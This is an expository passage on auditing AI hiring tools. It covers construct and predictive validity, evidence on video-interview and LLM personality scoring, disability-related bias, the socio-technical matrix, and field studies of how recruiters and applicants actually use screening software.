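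The auditor also needs evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the score doesn't pick up other traits. A conscientiousness score shouldn't correlate strongly with vocabulary, for example. Scores for two traits can correlate, because some traits are related, but they shouldn't correlate more strongly than the traits themselves do.

Jacobs and Wallach define predictive validity as a relationship between a tool's score and relevant facts that the vendor didn't use to produce the score, such as missed deadlines. They distinguish this from the usual check in computer science, whether a model can predict its training target for new people.

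Scores should also fit what researchers already know about a trait, a requirement Jacobs and Wallach call hypothesis validity. Conscientious students tend to get better grades, so a conscientiousness score unrelated to grades would be suspicious.

Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. If applicants learn that long answers score well, they will pad their answers, and the score may stop measuring what it measured before. An accurate measurement can also be the wrong one to use. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of setting a kitchen counter's height by the standing height of someone who uses a wheelchair.

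### A worked example: "learning agility"

Suppose a vendor sells a game as a test of "learning agility". Players work out a changing rule and tap the right shape as fast as they can. An auditor gives 100 people the game, an established test of how well they learn new material, and a simple test of reaction time. The auditor also has the results of an ordinary race and sex audit.

| Evidence | Result | How the auditor reads it |
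|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the learning test | 0.10 | The two share about 1% of their variation, so there is almost no sign of the named trait |
| Correlation with reaction time | 0.70 | The two share about half their variation, so the game mainly measures speed |
| Correlation between two sittings | 0.85 | The score is fairly consistent, but so is a person's speed |
| Impact ratios by race and sex | 0.95 or above | No adverse impact on these groups, and no evidence about learning |
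| Results by age and disability | None | A serious gap, given the correlation with speed |

Chance can't explain the pattern. With 100 players, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.10 to 0.29 for learning and from 0.58 to 0.79 for reaction time.

Even if the established learning test had a reliability of only 0.50, correcting for the unreliability of both tests would raise the correlation from 0.10 to only about 0.15. If the vendor argued that learning agility is different from what the established test measures, it would have to name another measure that the game should agree with, and show that it does. If the job requires fast reactions, the vendor could sell the game as a test of reaction time.

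The game passes the race and sex audit because average reaction times in this example are about the same across those groups. Suppose applicants over 55 learn as well as everyone else but react one standard deviation more slowly on average. Their average game score will be about 0.70 standard deviations lower. If the employer sets a cut-off that passes 50% of the younger applicants, about 24% of the older ones will pass, for an impact ratio of 0.48.

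Comparing age groups would reveal that problem. A similar comparison would be much less likely to detect a disadvantage for applicants with a hand tremor, because there may be few of them and they may not want to disclose the tremor. An auditor can tell from the correlation with reaction time that the tool may disadvantage both groups, even before anyone from either group has applied.

### Personality scores from video interviews

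*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the most thorough tests of this kind. The researchers collected mock interviews from 1,073 people in three groups of students and online workers, and built models to predict the Big Five traits from words, voice and facial movements. They trained some models on the participants' own answers to a personality questionnaire, and others on ratings by students who had an hour or two of instruction before watching the videos.

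The models trained on questionnaires did badly. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.12 with the questionnaire scores of people from the same group, and below 0.10 with those of people who had answered different interview questions. The models trained on observers' ratings did much better, with average correlations of about 0.40 for the same group and 0.37 for the other. For some traits, their scores matched the observers' ratings about as well as a single human rater's would.

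The table below shows the results by trait for the models that learned from observers. The last two columns come from 99 students who did the interview twice.

| Trait | Questionnaire vs. observers | Model vs. observers | Same model, two interviews | Different models, two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
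| Openness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Extraversion did well on every comparison, probably because people can see and hear it. For emotional stability, two models trained on different groups gave almost unrelated scores. An employer that switched from one model to the other would get a different ranking of applicants under the same trait name.

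The software doesn't fully explain the low correlations with questionnaires. The human observers' ratings of conscientiousness also barely agreed with the participants' own, and no model can match both sets of ratings when they differ so much. Hickman and colleagues regard a questionnaire as a record of someone's identity and an observer's rating as a record of their reputation, and they consider both useful. But an employer that buys a score trained on observers' ratings should know that it estimates the impression an applicant makes in an interview.

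The models also did not separate traits well. When Hickman and colleagues applied them to new groups, a model's scores for different traits correlated with each other at about 0.30 on average, not far below the 0.37 correlation between its scores and observers' ratings of the same trait. One reason may be that speaking more words raised both the extraversion and conscientiousness scores in all three groups. The extraversion scores also correlated with high school grades at about 0.21, at least as strongly as the conscientiousness scores did. Past research has linked extraversion to grades only weakly and inconsistently, so the extraversion score may partly reflect how fluently someone talks.

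Hickman and colleagues considered the features that recurred across their models conceptually relevant to the traits. That is reasonable for loudness and extraversion, but the agreeableness models in all three groups also gave higher scores to less hoarse voices. The software could therefore give a person with a voice disorder a lower agreeableness score, regardless of how agreeable she was.

Newer work with better interview questions still finds only moderate agreement between human raters and the applicants themselves. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions designed to draw out particular traits and had trained psychologists rate the answers of 646 mock job applicants. The psychologists' ratings correlated with applicants' self-descriptions at 0.42 for extraversion, 0.41 for conscientiousness, 0.25 for agreeableness and 0.22 for honesty-humility.

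In the same study, recruiters rated the applicants on integrity, collegiality, social versatility and willingness to develop, and on overall suitability for a management traineeship. In a statistical analysis, all five ratings reflected a single underlying factor. The four competency ratings together explained 87% of the variation in overall suitability. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the ratings are valid. The pattern could just as easily come from a halo effect, in which recruiters form a general impression of someone and then rate every quality to match. A vendor that trained software on these ratings could sell four scores that all measure much the same impression.

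### What HireVue's competency scores measure

HireVue has published more construct evidence than most vendors. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues tested models that scored real applicants on 15 competencies from their words alone. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue. The models' scores correlated with trained evaluators' ratings of the same answers at 0.66 on average. That is high, because the evaluators' averaged ratings had a reliability of about 0.66, which limits any model's correlation with them to roughly 0.81.

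This is strong evidence that the software can stand in for the evaluators. But the evaluators judged the same answers, so their ratings aren't an independent measure of how composed or dependable someone is at work. Scores for different competencies also correlated at 0.58 on average. Liff and colleagues call these correlations "moderate" and conclude that the scores are distinct but that the interview method probably has a large effect on all of them.

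The overlap matters because HireVue combines the scores for whichever competencies its job analysis selects. Suppose one employer chooses three competencies and another chooses three completely different ones. If every pair of competencies correlates at 0.58, the correlation between the two employers' total scores is

9 × 0.58 / (3 + 6 × 0.58) = 5.22 / 6.48 ≈ 0.81

The two employers would rank the same applicants in much the same order, even though they asked for different qualities. The job analysis would have less influence on who gets hired than either employer probably assumes.

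Across five organizations, the scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with job outcomes, without statistical corrections. That is useful to an employer, though it is about half the 0.47 that HireVue reported to its auditor in 2020.

Liff and colleagues also found very small differences by sex, race and age, partly because they had trained the models to keep such differences small. For several samples, they lacked self-reported demographics and used software to guess them from images in the videos. That software had been right about race 87% of the time in an earlier study, and wrong guesses tend to make differences between groups look smaller.

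### Games and ability tests

Published evidence on games comes mostly from vendors. HireVue reports that its cognitive games correlate at 0.51 to 0.67 with an established ability test, its personality games at 0.52 to 0.72 with personality questionnaires, and its emotional intelligence games at 0.36 to 0.45 with tests of related abilities. To interpret these figures, an auditor also needs the games' correlations with traits they aren't supposed to measure. Landers found that one of HireVue's "emotional stability" scales was closer to extraversion.

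A cognitive game that correlates strongly with an established ability test has good convergent evidence, but that correlation can also make adverse impact harder to avoid. If a game correlates at 0.51 to 0.67 with an ability test that has the usual Black–White gap of 0.79 standard deviations, and the rest of the game score is unrelated to race, the expected gap on the game is about 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations.

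If a vendor adjusts a game until the gap disappears, it has probably also changed what the game measures. The change might be an improvement, for example if it removed questions that depended on schooling, but the vendor should still recalculate the correlations. An auditor should ask whether the reported convergent and fairness figures come from the same version of the game.

### Traits inferred by language models

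A language model can estimate someone's personality from a transcript without special training, and it usually gives the same answer each time. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested this on 518 American adults who had talked to an interviewer about recent emotional and social experiences and filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire.

GPT-4o mini gave very consistent trait scores when the researchers ran it three times, with a reliability of 0.81 to 1.00. Reliability was perfect for conscientiousness, yet the model's conscientiousness scores correlated with participants' own scores at no more than about 0.21. The highest correlation for a whole trait from any model was 0.25. All three main models did worse than chance at predicting who would describe themselves as "outgoing, sociable". In related work, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on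 Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) also found no correlation of 0.26 or higher.

Running a model again on the same transcript is also an easy reliability test to pass, because it leaves out the variation in what a person says from day to day. Hickman and colleagues included that variation, and their average reliability fell to about 0.50.

There are reasons to expect better results in hiring. The questionnaire had only two items for each trait. If its reliability were as low as 0.50, correcting for that would raise the best correlation from 0.25 to 0.35. The interviews weren't about work, and the models were small and less capable than newer systems.

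*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each participant, asking questions written to reveal particular traits, such as how they had handled a recent mistake. A language model then scored the transcripts. The scores' correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. But only 33 people completed the study, so the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness and from 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion.

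Matšenas and colleagues also call the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits because the average scores didn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because shuffling the scores among the participants would make every individual's score meaningless without changing the averages. The participants rated both sets of results about equally accurate, but they had no job at stake, and people may accept a flattering description too readily.

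Language models look much better when researchers compare them with human raters. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), a model rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management skills. It agreed moderately with experts, about as well as they agreed with one another. An employer could reasonably use such a model to save the experts' time, but would still need other evidence that people who resolve a conflict well in the exercise also do so at work.

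### Disability as a test of the construct

Testing a tool on people with disabilities is a good way to find out what its scores measure, because a disability can separate a trait from its usual signs. A person may be calm but speak haltingly, or be interested in colleagues but avoid eye contact. If the tool gives such a person a low score for composure or collegiality, it is measuring speech or eye contact rather than the trait.

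The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has made a related argument about Aon, a large consultancy that sells hiring tests. The ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) asks the Federal Trade Commission to act over three products:

- ADEPT-15, a personality questionnaire. The ACLU argues that it tests for characteristics that are "close proxies" for autism, depression and anxiety, and that most jobs probably don't require them.
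- vidAssess-AI, a video interview. According to Legal Dive, the complaint objects that it uses AI to pick out remarks that match the ADEPT-15 traits, which would carry any bias in the questionnaire over into the interview.
- gridChallenge, a cognitive game. The ACLU cites Aon's own research, in which Black test-takers had the largest gap in average scores compared with white ones.

The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) quotes Aon as saying that its assessments are "fair" and "have no adverse impact". The ACLU could not establish whether anyone had checked how gridChallenge affects disabled people.

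An autistic, biracial applicant also filed a charge with the EEOC after an employer required the applicant to take ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack*. LFLegal's *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* accuses MarketStar, an employer, of using the tests without validating them for its own jobs. All of these are allegations.

The ACLU's argument about ADEPT-15 could succeed even if the questionnaire is accurate. If it correctly scores an autistic applicant as less outgoing than most people, the score has good construct validity, but the employer still has to show that the job requires someone outgoing. An interview tool that scores a flat tone of voice as a lack of interest has a different problem, because its score is wrong about the applicant. An auditor needs a job analysis to check for the first problem and construct evidence to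 check for the second.

The Americans with Disabilities Act comes closer than any of the newer laws on hiring software to requiring evidence that a test measures the trait it names. When a disability impairs an applicant's senses, speech or use of the hands, the employer must choose and give tests so that they measure the intended skill rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired ability. An applicant can rely on this rule without proving a gap between groups.

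An auditor can test for the problem with fairly few people. For example, applicants who stutter and applicants who don't could answer the same questions once by speaking and once by typing. If typing raises the problem-solving scores of those who stutter much more than it raises the others' scores, the spoken score partly measures speech. The auditor would need to vary which format came first, because people may improve with practice.

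*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) distinguishes failing to demonstrate a competency in an interview from demonstrating a lack of it. An applicant who gives a two-sentence answer about teamwork may be bad at teamwork, or may have misheard the question. Software that must always return a number gives the same score in either case. A tool that could report "not enough evidence" would let the employer ask again or offer another format.

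### Whether the existing standards are enough

Many work psychologists think the profession already has the right rules and vendors ignore them. These rules are mainly in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* and the *Principles* of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the profession's American association. Hickman and colleagues point out that the *Standards* call for evidence for every intended use of a test, and for new evidence after a major change, such as new questions. But some vendors train a model on one set of interview questions and then let employers write their own.

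Their study supports this position by showing that the required test is practical and useful. Changing the questions made little difference on average, but for the models from two of the groups, agreement with observers on agreeableness fell from above 0.40 to 0.28. A vendor could use such results to decide which scores to withdraw when an employer changes the questions. Hickman told Virginia Tech that automated interviews could become "an objective, consistent method for evaluating candidates".

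However, the standards leave much to judgment. They can call for a vendor to report how strongly its scores for different traits correlate, but they don't establish whether a correlation of 0.58 is too high. Hickman and colleagues also note that nobody has established what level of retest reliability is adequate for an interview. A vendor can therefore follow the standards, publish mediocre results and describe them favourably. Better compliance would still be a large improvement, because buyers could see the numbers.

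Some practitioners consider it unnecessary to test which trait a score measures if the score predicts performance, as biodata questionnaires do. That argument is good when an employer has tested the score on its own applicants, but much weaker when a vendor sells the score under a trait name. An employer that picks a "composure" score to hire for an emergency call centre usually has no data of its own on whether the score predicts performance in that job, so it is relying on the name. Evidence from other organizations helps only if the new job needs whatever made the score predictive there.

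A calculation shows how little of the prediction may come from the named trait. Conscientiousness questionnaires correlate with job performance at about 0.21. In new interviews, the video scores that Hickman and colleagues trained on questionnaires correlated with questionnaire conscientiousness at about 0.04. If the video scores predicted performance only through that trait, their correlation with performance would be

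0.04 × 0.21 ≈ 0.01

If such a score had a 0.20 correlation with job performance, nearly all of its predictive power would have to come from something other than the trait it names. That might be verbal ability, which could be a good reason to hire someone, or an accent that supervisors like. The employer would need construct evidence to find out which.

Critics such as Sloane and colleagues question whether claims that tools can reveal qualities such as "cultural fit" have any sound basis. The recruiters' ratings of four competencies reflected a single general impression, which gives this criticism some support.

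The criticism doesn't apply equally to every trait. *Construct and criterion validity of the HEXACO Medium School Inventory Extended (MSI-E)* reports on a personality questionnaire for schoolchildren. The children's own scores correlated with observers' scores for the same trait at 0.53 to 0.71, while correlations between different traits were at most 0.37. Auditors hope to see this pattern, which would be hard to explain if test sellers had invented the traits, but it doesn't show that software can detect those traits in a short video.

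"Cultural fit" is much harder to defend. Jacobs and Wallach accept measuring a concept with competing meanings, as long as people say which one they are using. An employer might mean that an applicant shares its stated values, would get along with the team or resembles the people who already work there. Each meaning calls for different evidence, and an applicant could do well on one and badly on another. If an employer means resemblance to current staff, a tool might measure it accurately, but the employer would still have to explain why the job requires it.

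## Tracing a tool's assumptions with interviews, documents and observation

To find out why a vendor thinks a game or a LinkedIn profile can predict job performance, an auditor has to read documents and talk to the people who build and use the product. In 2022, Sloane and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called the socio-technical matrix. Other researchers have interviewed recruiters and applicants, or spent months watching a company hire. They found habits that an auditor with only the scores would miss. Some recruiters lowered the cut-off when applicants were scarce, and others accepted a model's choices without checking them.

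### The seven elements

The matrix is a form with seven entries. Sloane and colleagues suggest questions for each entry and places to look for the answers.

| Element | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What is it called? | Sales material |
| Hiring stage | Where in the hiring process do employers use it? | Sales material, checked against a standard list of stages |
| Goal | What do the vendor and the employer want it to do? | Sales material; interviews with developers and hiring managers |
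| Data | What data did the developers train and test it on, and what data does it process now? | The same interviews; the data themselves |
| Function | How does it work, and what does it optimize? | The same interviews; the model and the product |
| Assumption | Why should an applicant's data tell a hiring manager anything useful? | The same interviews |
| Intellectual origins | Where does the assumption come from, and what have its critics said? | Archives; the same interviews; observation of developers and hiring managers at work |

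An outsider can usually find a tool's name, stage and goal on the vendor's website. Its data and function are harder to establish without the developers' help. The assumption often follows from the function. For example, if a tool compares applicants' résumés with those of successful employees, the vendor must believe that whatever made those employees successful appears in their résumés.

The auditor should interview hiring managers as well as developers, because the two may describe different uses. Sloane told The Cavalier Daily, a student newspaper, that recruiters sometimes use tools in ways the designers didn't intend (*U.Va.’s Sloane Lab explores how AI is used in the hiring process*, 2025). For example, a vendor might sell a ranking to help recruiters decide whom to call first, but a busy recruiter might use it to decide whom to reject.

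For the last entry, which Sloane and colleagues call "epistemological roots", the auditor researches the history of the ideas behind a tool. They trace software that infers personality from tone of voice, for example, to theories of personality types and to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies.

Developers already summarize their own models in documents called model cards. The matrix is also for people outside the company, including job seekers. They can look for evidence in vendors' case studies and federal trademark filings, though these rarely explain how a model works.

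### Four completed entries

Sloane and colleagues filled in the matrix for four screening tools, using public information about the products and historical research on the claims behind them. The tools were Hiretual, which used online profiles to match candidates to jobs; Codility, which set programming tests; pymetrics; and Humantic.

| Tool | Quality it judges | Data | Function | Assumption | Intellectual origins |
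|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiretual | Experience | Résumés, professional and social media profiles, the company's own database | Profiles people and matches them to jobs | A person's profiles show whether they fit a job | Social network theory: your connections reveal who you are |
| Codility | Skill | Coding exercises | Screens people in or out by test result | Coding tests predict job skills | Vocational aptitude testing: test scores predict ability |
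| pymetrics | Ability | Gameplay of applicants and workers | Screens people in or out by gameplay | Gameplay predicts success in a job | Eugenics: intelligence and ability are innate, and tests reveal them |
| Humantic | Personality | Résumés, LinkedIn and Twitter | Profiles personality and matches people to jobs | Personality predicts fit with a job | Personality types: personality is stable and predicts performance |

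These entries are short, and better access would change some of them. For example, the records that researchers later obtained from pymetrics would let an auditor restate the company's assumption as the belief that good candidates resemble the client's current staff. That version is more useful because the auditor could then ask who those employees were and why the client chose them.

The Hiretual entry has a similar weakness. If the software only compared job titles and skills, an applicant's connections would be irrelevant, and the entry would be wrong to trace the tool to social network theory. A developer could probably clarify this in a short interview.

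### Checking the intention as well as the tool

Suppose a vendor sells software that rates trustworthiness from video interviews, using a model trained on clips that viewers labelled "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy". An auditor finds that the model reproduces 90% of the labels, equally well for men and women. The software works as intended, but this doesn't show that it measures trustworthiness, because the viewers had no way of knowing who was trustworthy.

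Sloane and colleagues argue that an auditor can't discover this fault by comparing the tool's results with its purpose, because the fault is in the purpose itself. A good result may even do harm by giving employers a reason to trust the product. They apply the argument to tests of construct validity too, since an auditor might establish that a tool measures extraversion accurately without ever asking whether the employer should select for it.

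The argument is convincing against any audit that accepts the vendor's target, which includes every audit that only compares selection rates. But it doesn't apply to all statistical tests. An auditor could compare trustworthiness scores with later cases of theft or false expense claims. A correlation close to zero in a large sample would be evidence against both the particular model and the idea of judging trustworthiness this way.

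But the auditor still has to choose the outcome. Theft is hard to use because few employees steal and the company catches only some of those who do. If the auditor used supervisors' ratings of honesty instead, the study might again measure who looks honest. Before choosing an outcome, the auditor needs to ask managers what they mean by a trustworthy employee and how they would notice one.

### Errors from earlier stages

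Upturn (2018) describes hiring as a series of smaller decisions, and Sloane and colleagues borrow its list of stages. They argue that errors carry over from each tool to the next, so an audit of a single tool can produce a correct but misleading result.

Suppose 400 women and 600 men are qualified for a job. An outreach tool contacts 100 of the women and 400 of the men, who all apply. A résumé ranker then passes half of the applicants from each group.

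| | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 | 600 | |
| Contacted by the outreach tool | 100 (25%) | 400 (67%) | 0.38 |
| Passed by the résumé ranker | 50 (50%) | 200 (50%) | 1.00 |

The ranker treats the two groups equally, but women make up only 20% of the shortlist, compared with 40% of the qualified people.

A later hiring tool can remove people who got through an earlier one by mistake, and although it can't bring back people who never reached it, the employer may find some of them another way. Sloane and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the later tool is only as unbiased as the earlier one. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment firm where software ranks the candidates in a database. A recruiter checks the list, then sends on the top-ranked people together with others from LinkedIn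 and job advertisements. Someone the software ranks low might therefore still get through by answering an advertisement. The researchers learned about this route by interviewing two recruiters and a developer. Without such an account, an auditor wouldn't know which selection rates to compare.

Research on human employers also suggests that discrimination at one stage of hiring is a poor guide to discrimination across the whole process. Vecchione and colleagues cite Quillian and others' review of more than 100 field experiments on racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants to the job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

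### Whether an idea's origins matter

The most provocative entry in the matrix links pymetrics to eugenics, the movement to "improve" populations by controlling who has children. Sloane and colleagues also cite a 1986 essay by the philosopher Ian Hacking to support their claim that social scientists have thoroughly debunked the idea of innate ability.

Mental testing's historical ties to eugenics don't settle whether a test works. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", was a pioneer of mental testing, and he also introduced correlation, which auditors now use to expose bad tests. A hiring test doesn't depend on ability being innate. If training improves both people's scores and their work, the scores can still predict who will do the job well. Cognitive ability tests have some power to predict performance, whatever their early promoters believed about heredity.

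The entry is also weak as a history of pymetrics. Public material about the company's games is thin evidence that their designers thought ability was innate, and several of the games concerned traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks, which aren't abilities in the usual sense. Sloane and colleagues traced Codility to a much milder idea, that test scores predict ability, and that idea would fit pymetrics about as well.

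Despite these objections, tracing an assumption's history is useful because people often stop questioning an assumption once it is old and familiar, and its history can show an auditor what to test. The entry for Humantic is the best example. Its vendor relied on the old idea that personality is stable, and Rhea and colleagues started their stability audit from that assumption.

Pymetrics reused stored results for months, which makes sense only if the qualities it measured change slowly. An auditor could test this assumption by asking some people to play the games again after a few weeks of practice. If their scores rose sharply, the stored results would put applicants who had never practised at a disadvantage.

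Knowing where an idea came from is therefore useful for choosing tests, but it isn't a reliable way to judge whether the idea is sound. Sloane and colleagues partly accept this, since they acknowledge that an audit may find a construct "sound and necessary" for a hiring decision.

### Later uses of the matrix

Sloane and colleagues describe the matrix as only a proposal and call for research on whether using it reduces harm. Its closest successor is the Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI Index, a public database that Sloane's laboratory at the University of Virginia released in November 2025.

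In *Human Resource Management and AI*, Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025) explain that they built it from 1,069 exhibitors at an annual trade conference and the products that recruiters had mentioned in interviews, ending up with 113 products. For each one they recorded what the product does, what the vendor claims, what those claims assume and how clearly the vendor explains its AI. These categories resemble the matrix's goal, function and assumption, but don't include intellectual origins.

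*The Talent Acquisition and Recruiting AI (TARAI) Index* (Simpson and Sloane, 2025) describes a database built from marketing material and more than 100 interviews. The team read vendors' websites because recruiters often have no other source. An employer can use the database to learn what a vendor promises, but would need other evidence that the promise is true. Even the promises can be unclear, and Sloane told The Cavalier Daily she was surprised by how much work it took to establish what a tool was for.

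Listing an assumption is also easier than evaluating it. HireVue claims that its product can validate the skills a job requires. Simpson and colleagues identify the underlying assumption that tests accurately predict success at work, and correctly object that personality and skill assessments are not "universally effective". But job knowledge tests predict performance much better than conscientiousness questionnaires do, so an employer has more reason to accept the assumption for job knowledge tests.

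The team refined the database in workshops with students, academics, recruiters and HR executives. Such workshops can show whether people understand the entries, but not whether employers who consult the database buy better tools or treat applicants more fairly.

### Seven months at "MultiCo"

Statistics on scores seldom show what recruiters do with the scores. For *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) observed how recruiters used them at a European consumer goods company they call "MultiCo". They spent 726 hours observing between October 2018 and April 2019, including at 110 meetings and 27 selection events. They also conducted 32 formal and 18 informal interviews with candidates, staff and the vendor's employees.

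More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee jobs at MultiCo. The company hoped to remove personal bias by using neuroscience games and recorded video interviews it had bought from a vendor. Its data scientists compared applicants with top-performing employees and gave each applicant a "match" percentage.

The personnel staff planned to treat all applicants alike by rejecting everyone below a fixed cut-off. But some programmes attracted far fewer applicants than others, and managers had places to fill. For a popular management programme in Germany, the staff required a match of at least 85%. For a supply programme in Britain, they accepted that they had to be less selective. They also let through candidates who missed the cut-off by a point. An auditor who calculated impact ratios at the official cut-off would have been testing a rule the company no longer followed. Vecchione and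 colleagues give a similar example from face recognition, where Amazon recommended a 99% confidence threshold for police work but set the product's default at 80%.

Managers had their own objections. One was furious that he couldn't hire his intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30%. Others feared that the company was "cloning people", so they began to look for qualities the games didn't measure. This makes it harder to validate the scores against managers' decisions, because if managers deliberately look for something else, the two can correlate weakly without either being wrong.

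Candidates also found ways around the system. Staff had told candidates the games were impossible to fake, but one explained how two people could cheat at a memory game by photographing the figures. Another got a very low score, opened a second account and got a high one. The company rejected him for taking an unfair advantage. It could also have treated his scores as a sign that the test might be unreliable, since practice or chance might have produced the increase.

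The fieldwork also uncovered a problem with the data. The analytics manager learned that one group of candidates had skipped the algorithmic filter and that a recruiter had used the wrong algorithm for an extra week. She worried that this had spoiled her comparison of hiring before and after the software was introduced. An outside auditor who received only the final spreadsheet might never have learned about either problem.

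By spring 2019, assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. A personnel manager asked whether the software worked, and the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did. Both questions were reasonable, and the trainees' later performance would have been better evidence for answering them than either side's confidence.

The company had been less cautious about an earlier result. In a pilot, assessors tended to choose extraverted candidates, while 40 top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The personnel team took this as proof that the assessors were biased and cited it at every final panel. But the average of 40 people can differ from the staff average by 0.3 standard deviations through chance alone, and van den Broek and colleagues don't say how large the difference was. The company had also picked its top performers by their appraisal scores,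 which may themselves have been biased.

Developers also rely on human judgment. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek et al., 2021) reports a two-year study of a team building a hiring system for a large international organization. The developers set out to keep the organization's hiring experts "out the loop", but ended up alternating between excluding their knowledge and using it. An auditor who asked only about the training data could overlook the decisions about when to use that knowledge.

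Company records can also reveal problems in how people use hiring software. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) used employment records and job applications to compare traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers. Algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity, contrary to the company's intentions. They attribute this mainly to how recruiting managers responded to the automated process, not to bias in the algorithms. An audit of the software alone could therefore have found no problem even though the workforce became less diverse. The records include the managers' choices but not their reasons, which an interviewer could ask about.

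These cases don't settle whether employers should prevent or encourage overrides of scores. An override might have saved a good intern at MultiCo, but the overrides that Hoffman and colleagues studied led to hires who left sooner. An auditor needs to know how often overrides happen, who benefits from them and how those people do in the job.

### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters may also defer to software without seeing it as deference. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring. The interviews took place between September and December 2025. Most of the recruiters felt that they alone made the decisions. One director said his team didn't use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". But he also said that Gemini transcribed conversations with hiring managers and that AI then helped draft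 the interview questions and scoring rubrics, leaving his team little to do.

Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because the agent followed her instructions. A different recruiter in the study saw no need to double-check the candidates her filter removed.

Answers like these matter for New York's audit law because the law's coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. An employer might decide that its software was exempt after asking the recruiter who was in charge, but change its mind after watching her work for a morning.

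The interviews also show how much software can influence hiring before it scores anyone. Castleman and colleagues used the job description as the standard in their tests, but at some companies a language model helps write that description. A second model could then follow the description perfectly and still select for a requirement that nobody at the company had considered. AI also summarizes interviews for hiring managers. One recruiter said it was very uncommon for anyone to go back to the transcript, so a manager would probably never find out if the summary left out a candidate's best answer.

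Some recruiters react to AI by trusting their instincts more. They suspect applicants of using chatbots, so a résumé that matches the job too well, or has key words in bold, can count against the applicant. Several said they fell back on "vibe checks" and their sense of a company's culture. Language models favored machine-written summaries in the experiments, so the polish that helps a résumé with screening software may put off the person who reads it next.

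Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions, and the recruiters' detailed descriptions of their work support this well. They also conclude that AI has not improved the quality of hires and may be raising turnover, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from recruiters' impressions instead of employment records.

Other recruiters are openly sceptical. A sales director at a staffing agency told Simpson and colleagues that ranking tools reward people for stuffing their résumés with keywords. A senior recruiter disliked having to grade interview answers as excellent, good, bad or poor, because he didn't feel entitled to judge which were great and which merely good. His doubt is useful to an auditor because some vendors train models on human ratings, and a rater who picks grades half-heartedly will add error to the data the model learns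 from.

### What applicants can tell an auditor

Applicants see parts of the hiring process that employers and vendors may not. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind or low-vision people between June and September 2024. One participant pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator to find the most frequent words, then used them in cover letters. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. If many applicants do this, a keyword score will partly measure whether an applicant knows these techniques.

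One participant avoided AI altogether, partly hoping employers would too, and worried about software that rejected everyone who didn't drive. An auditor can check for such a rule by looking for a driving question among the rejection rules and asking whether the job involves driving. Comparing selection rates by race and sex would not reveal it.

Inaccessible application forms also affect who appears in the data. Imteyaz and colleagues cite research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete applications on their own. Someone who gives up halfway never gets a score, so an audit of scores can't count her as rejected. *Better Together* describes a similar loss of applicants in an experiment with technology jobs, where requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number of people who continued with their applications by about 53%. Women and the most qualified applicants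 were especially likely to drop out. Interviews with the people who left could help explain why.

Applicants are a less reliable source on how the software works. The participants believed that algorithms had rejected them within seconds, but they couldn't see who or what had made the decision. Four of the 17 hadn't applied for any jobs in the past year. Imteyaz and colleagues also write that AI hiring systems misrepresented participants' professional identities, but their main examples come from tools for job seekers. For instance, LinkedIn's biography writer credited one woman with programming languages she didn't know. That error isn't evidence of how employers' screening software processes résumés.

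Applicants can also say what treatment they consider fair. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies by Zhou and others in which applicants thought more highly of an organization when a human manager reviewed an AI rejection. An employer that advertises such a review should make sure it happens, since some recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they rarely check what the software filters out.

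### How fieldwork goes wrong

Researchers can study only the people and companies that give them access. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people on LinkedIn, and 19 took part. Recruiters who were breaking company rules had good reason to ignore the message. MultiCo trained its managers to recognise unconscious bias and allowed observers into its meetings for seven months. A careless employer would be less likely to agree to be observed, so published fieldwork may make hiring look more conscientious than it usually is.

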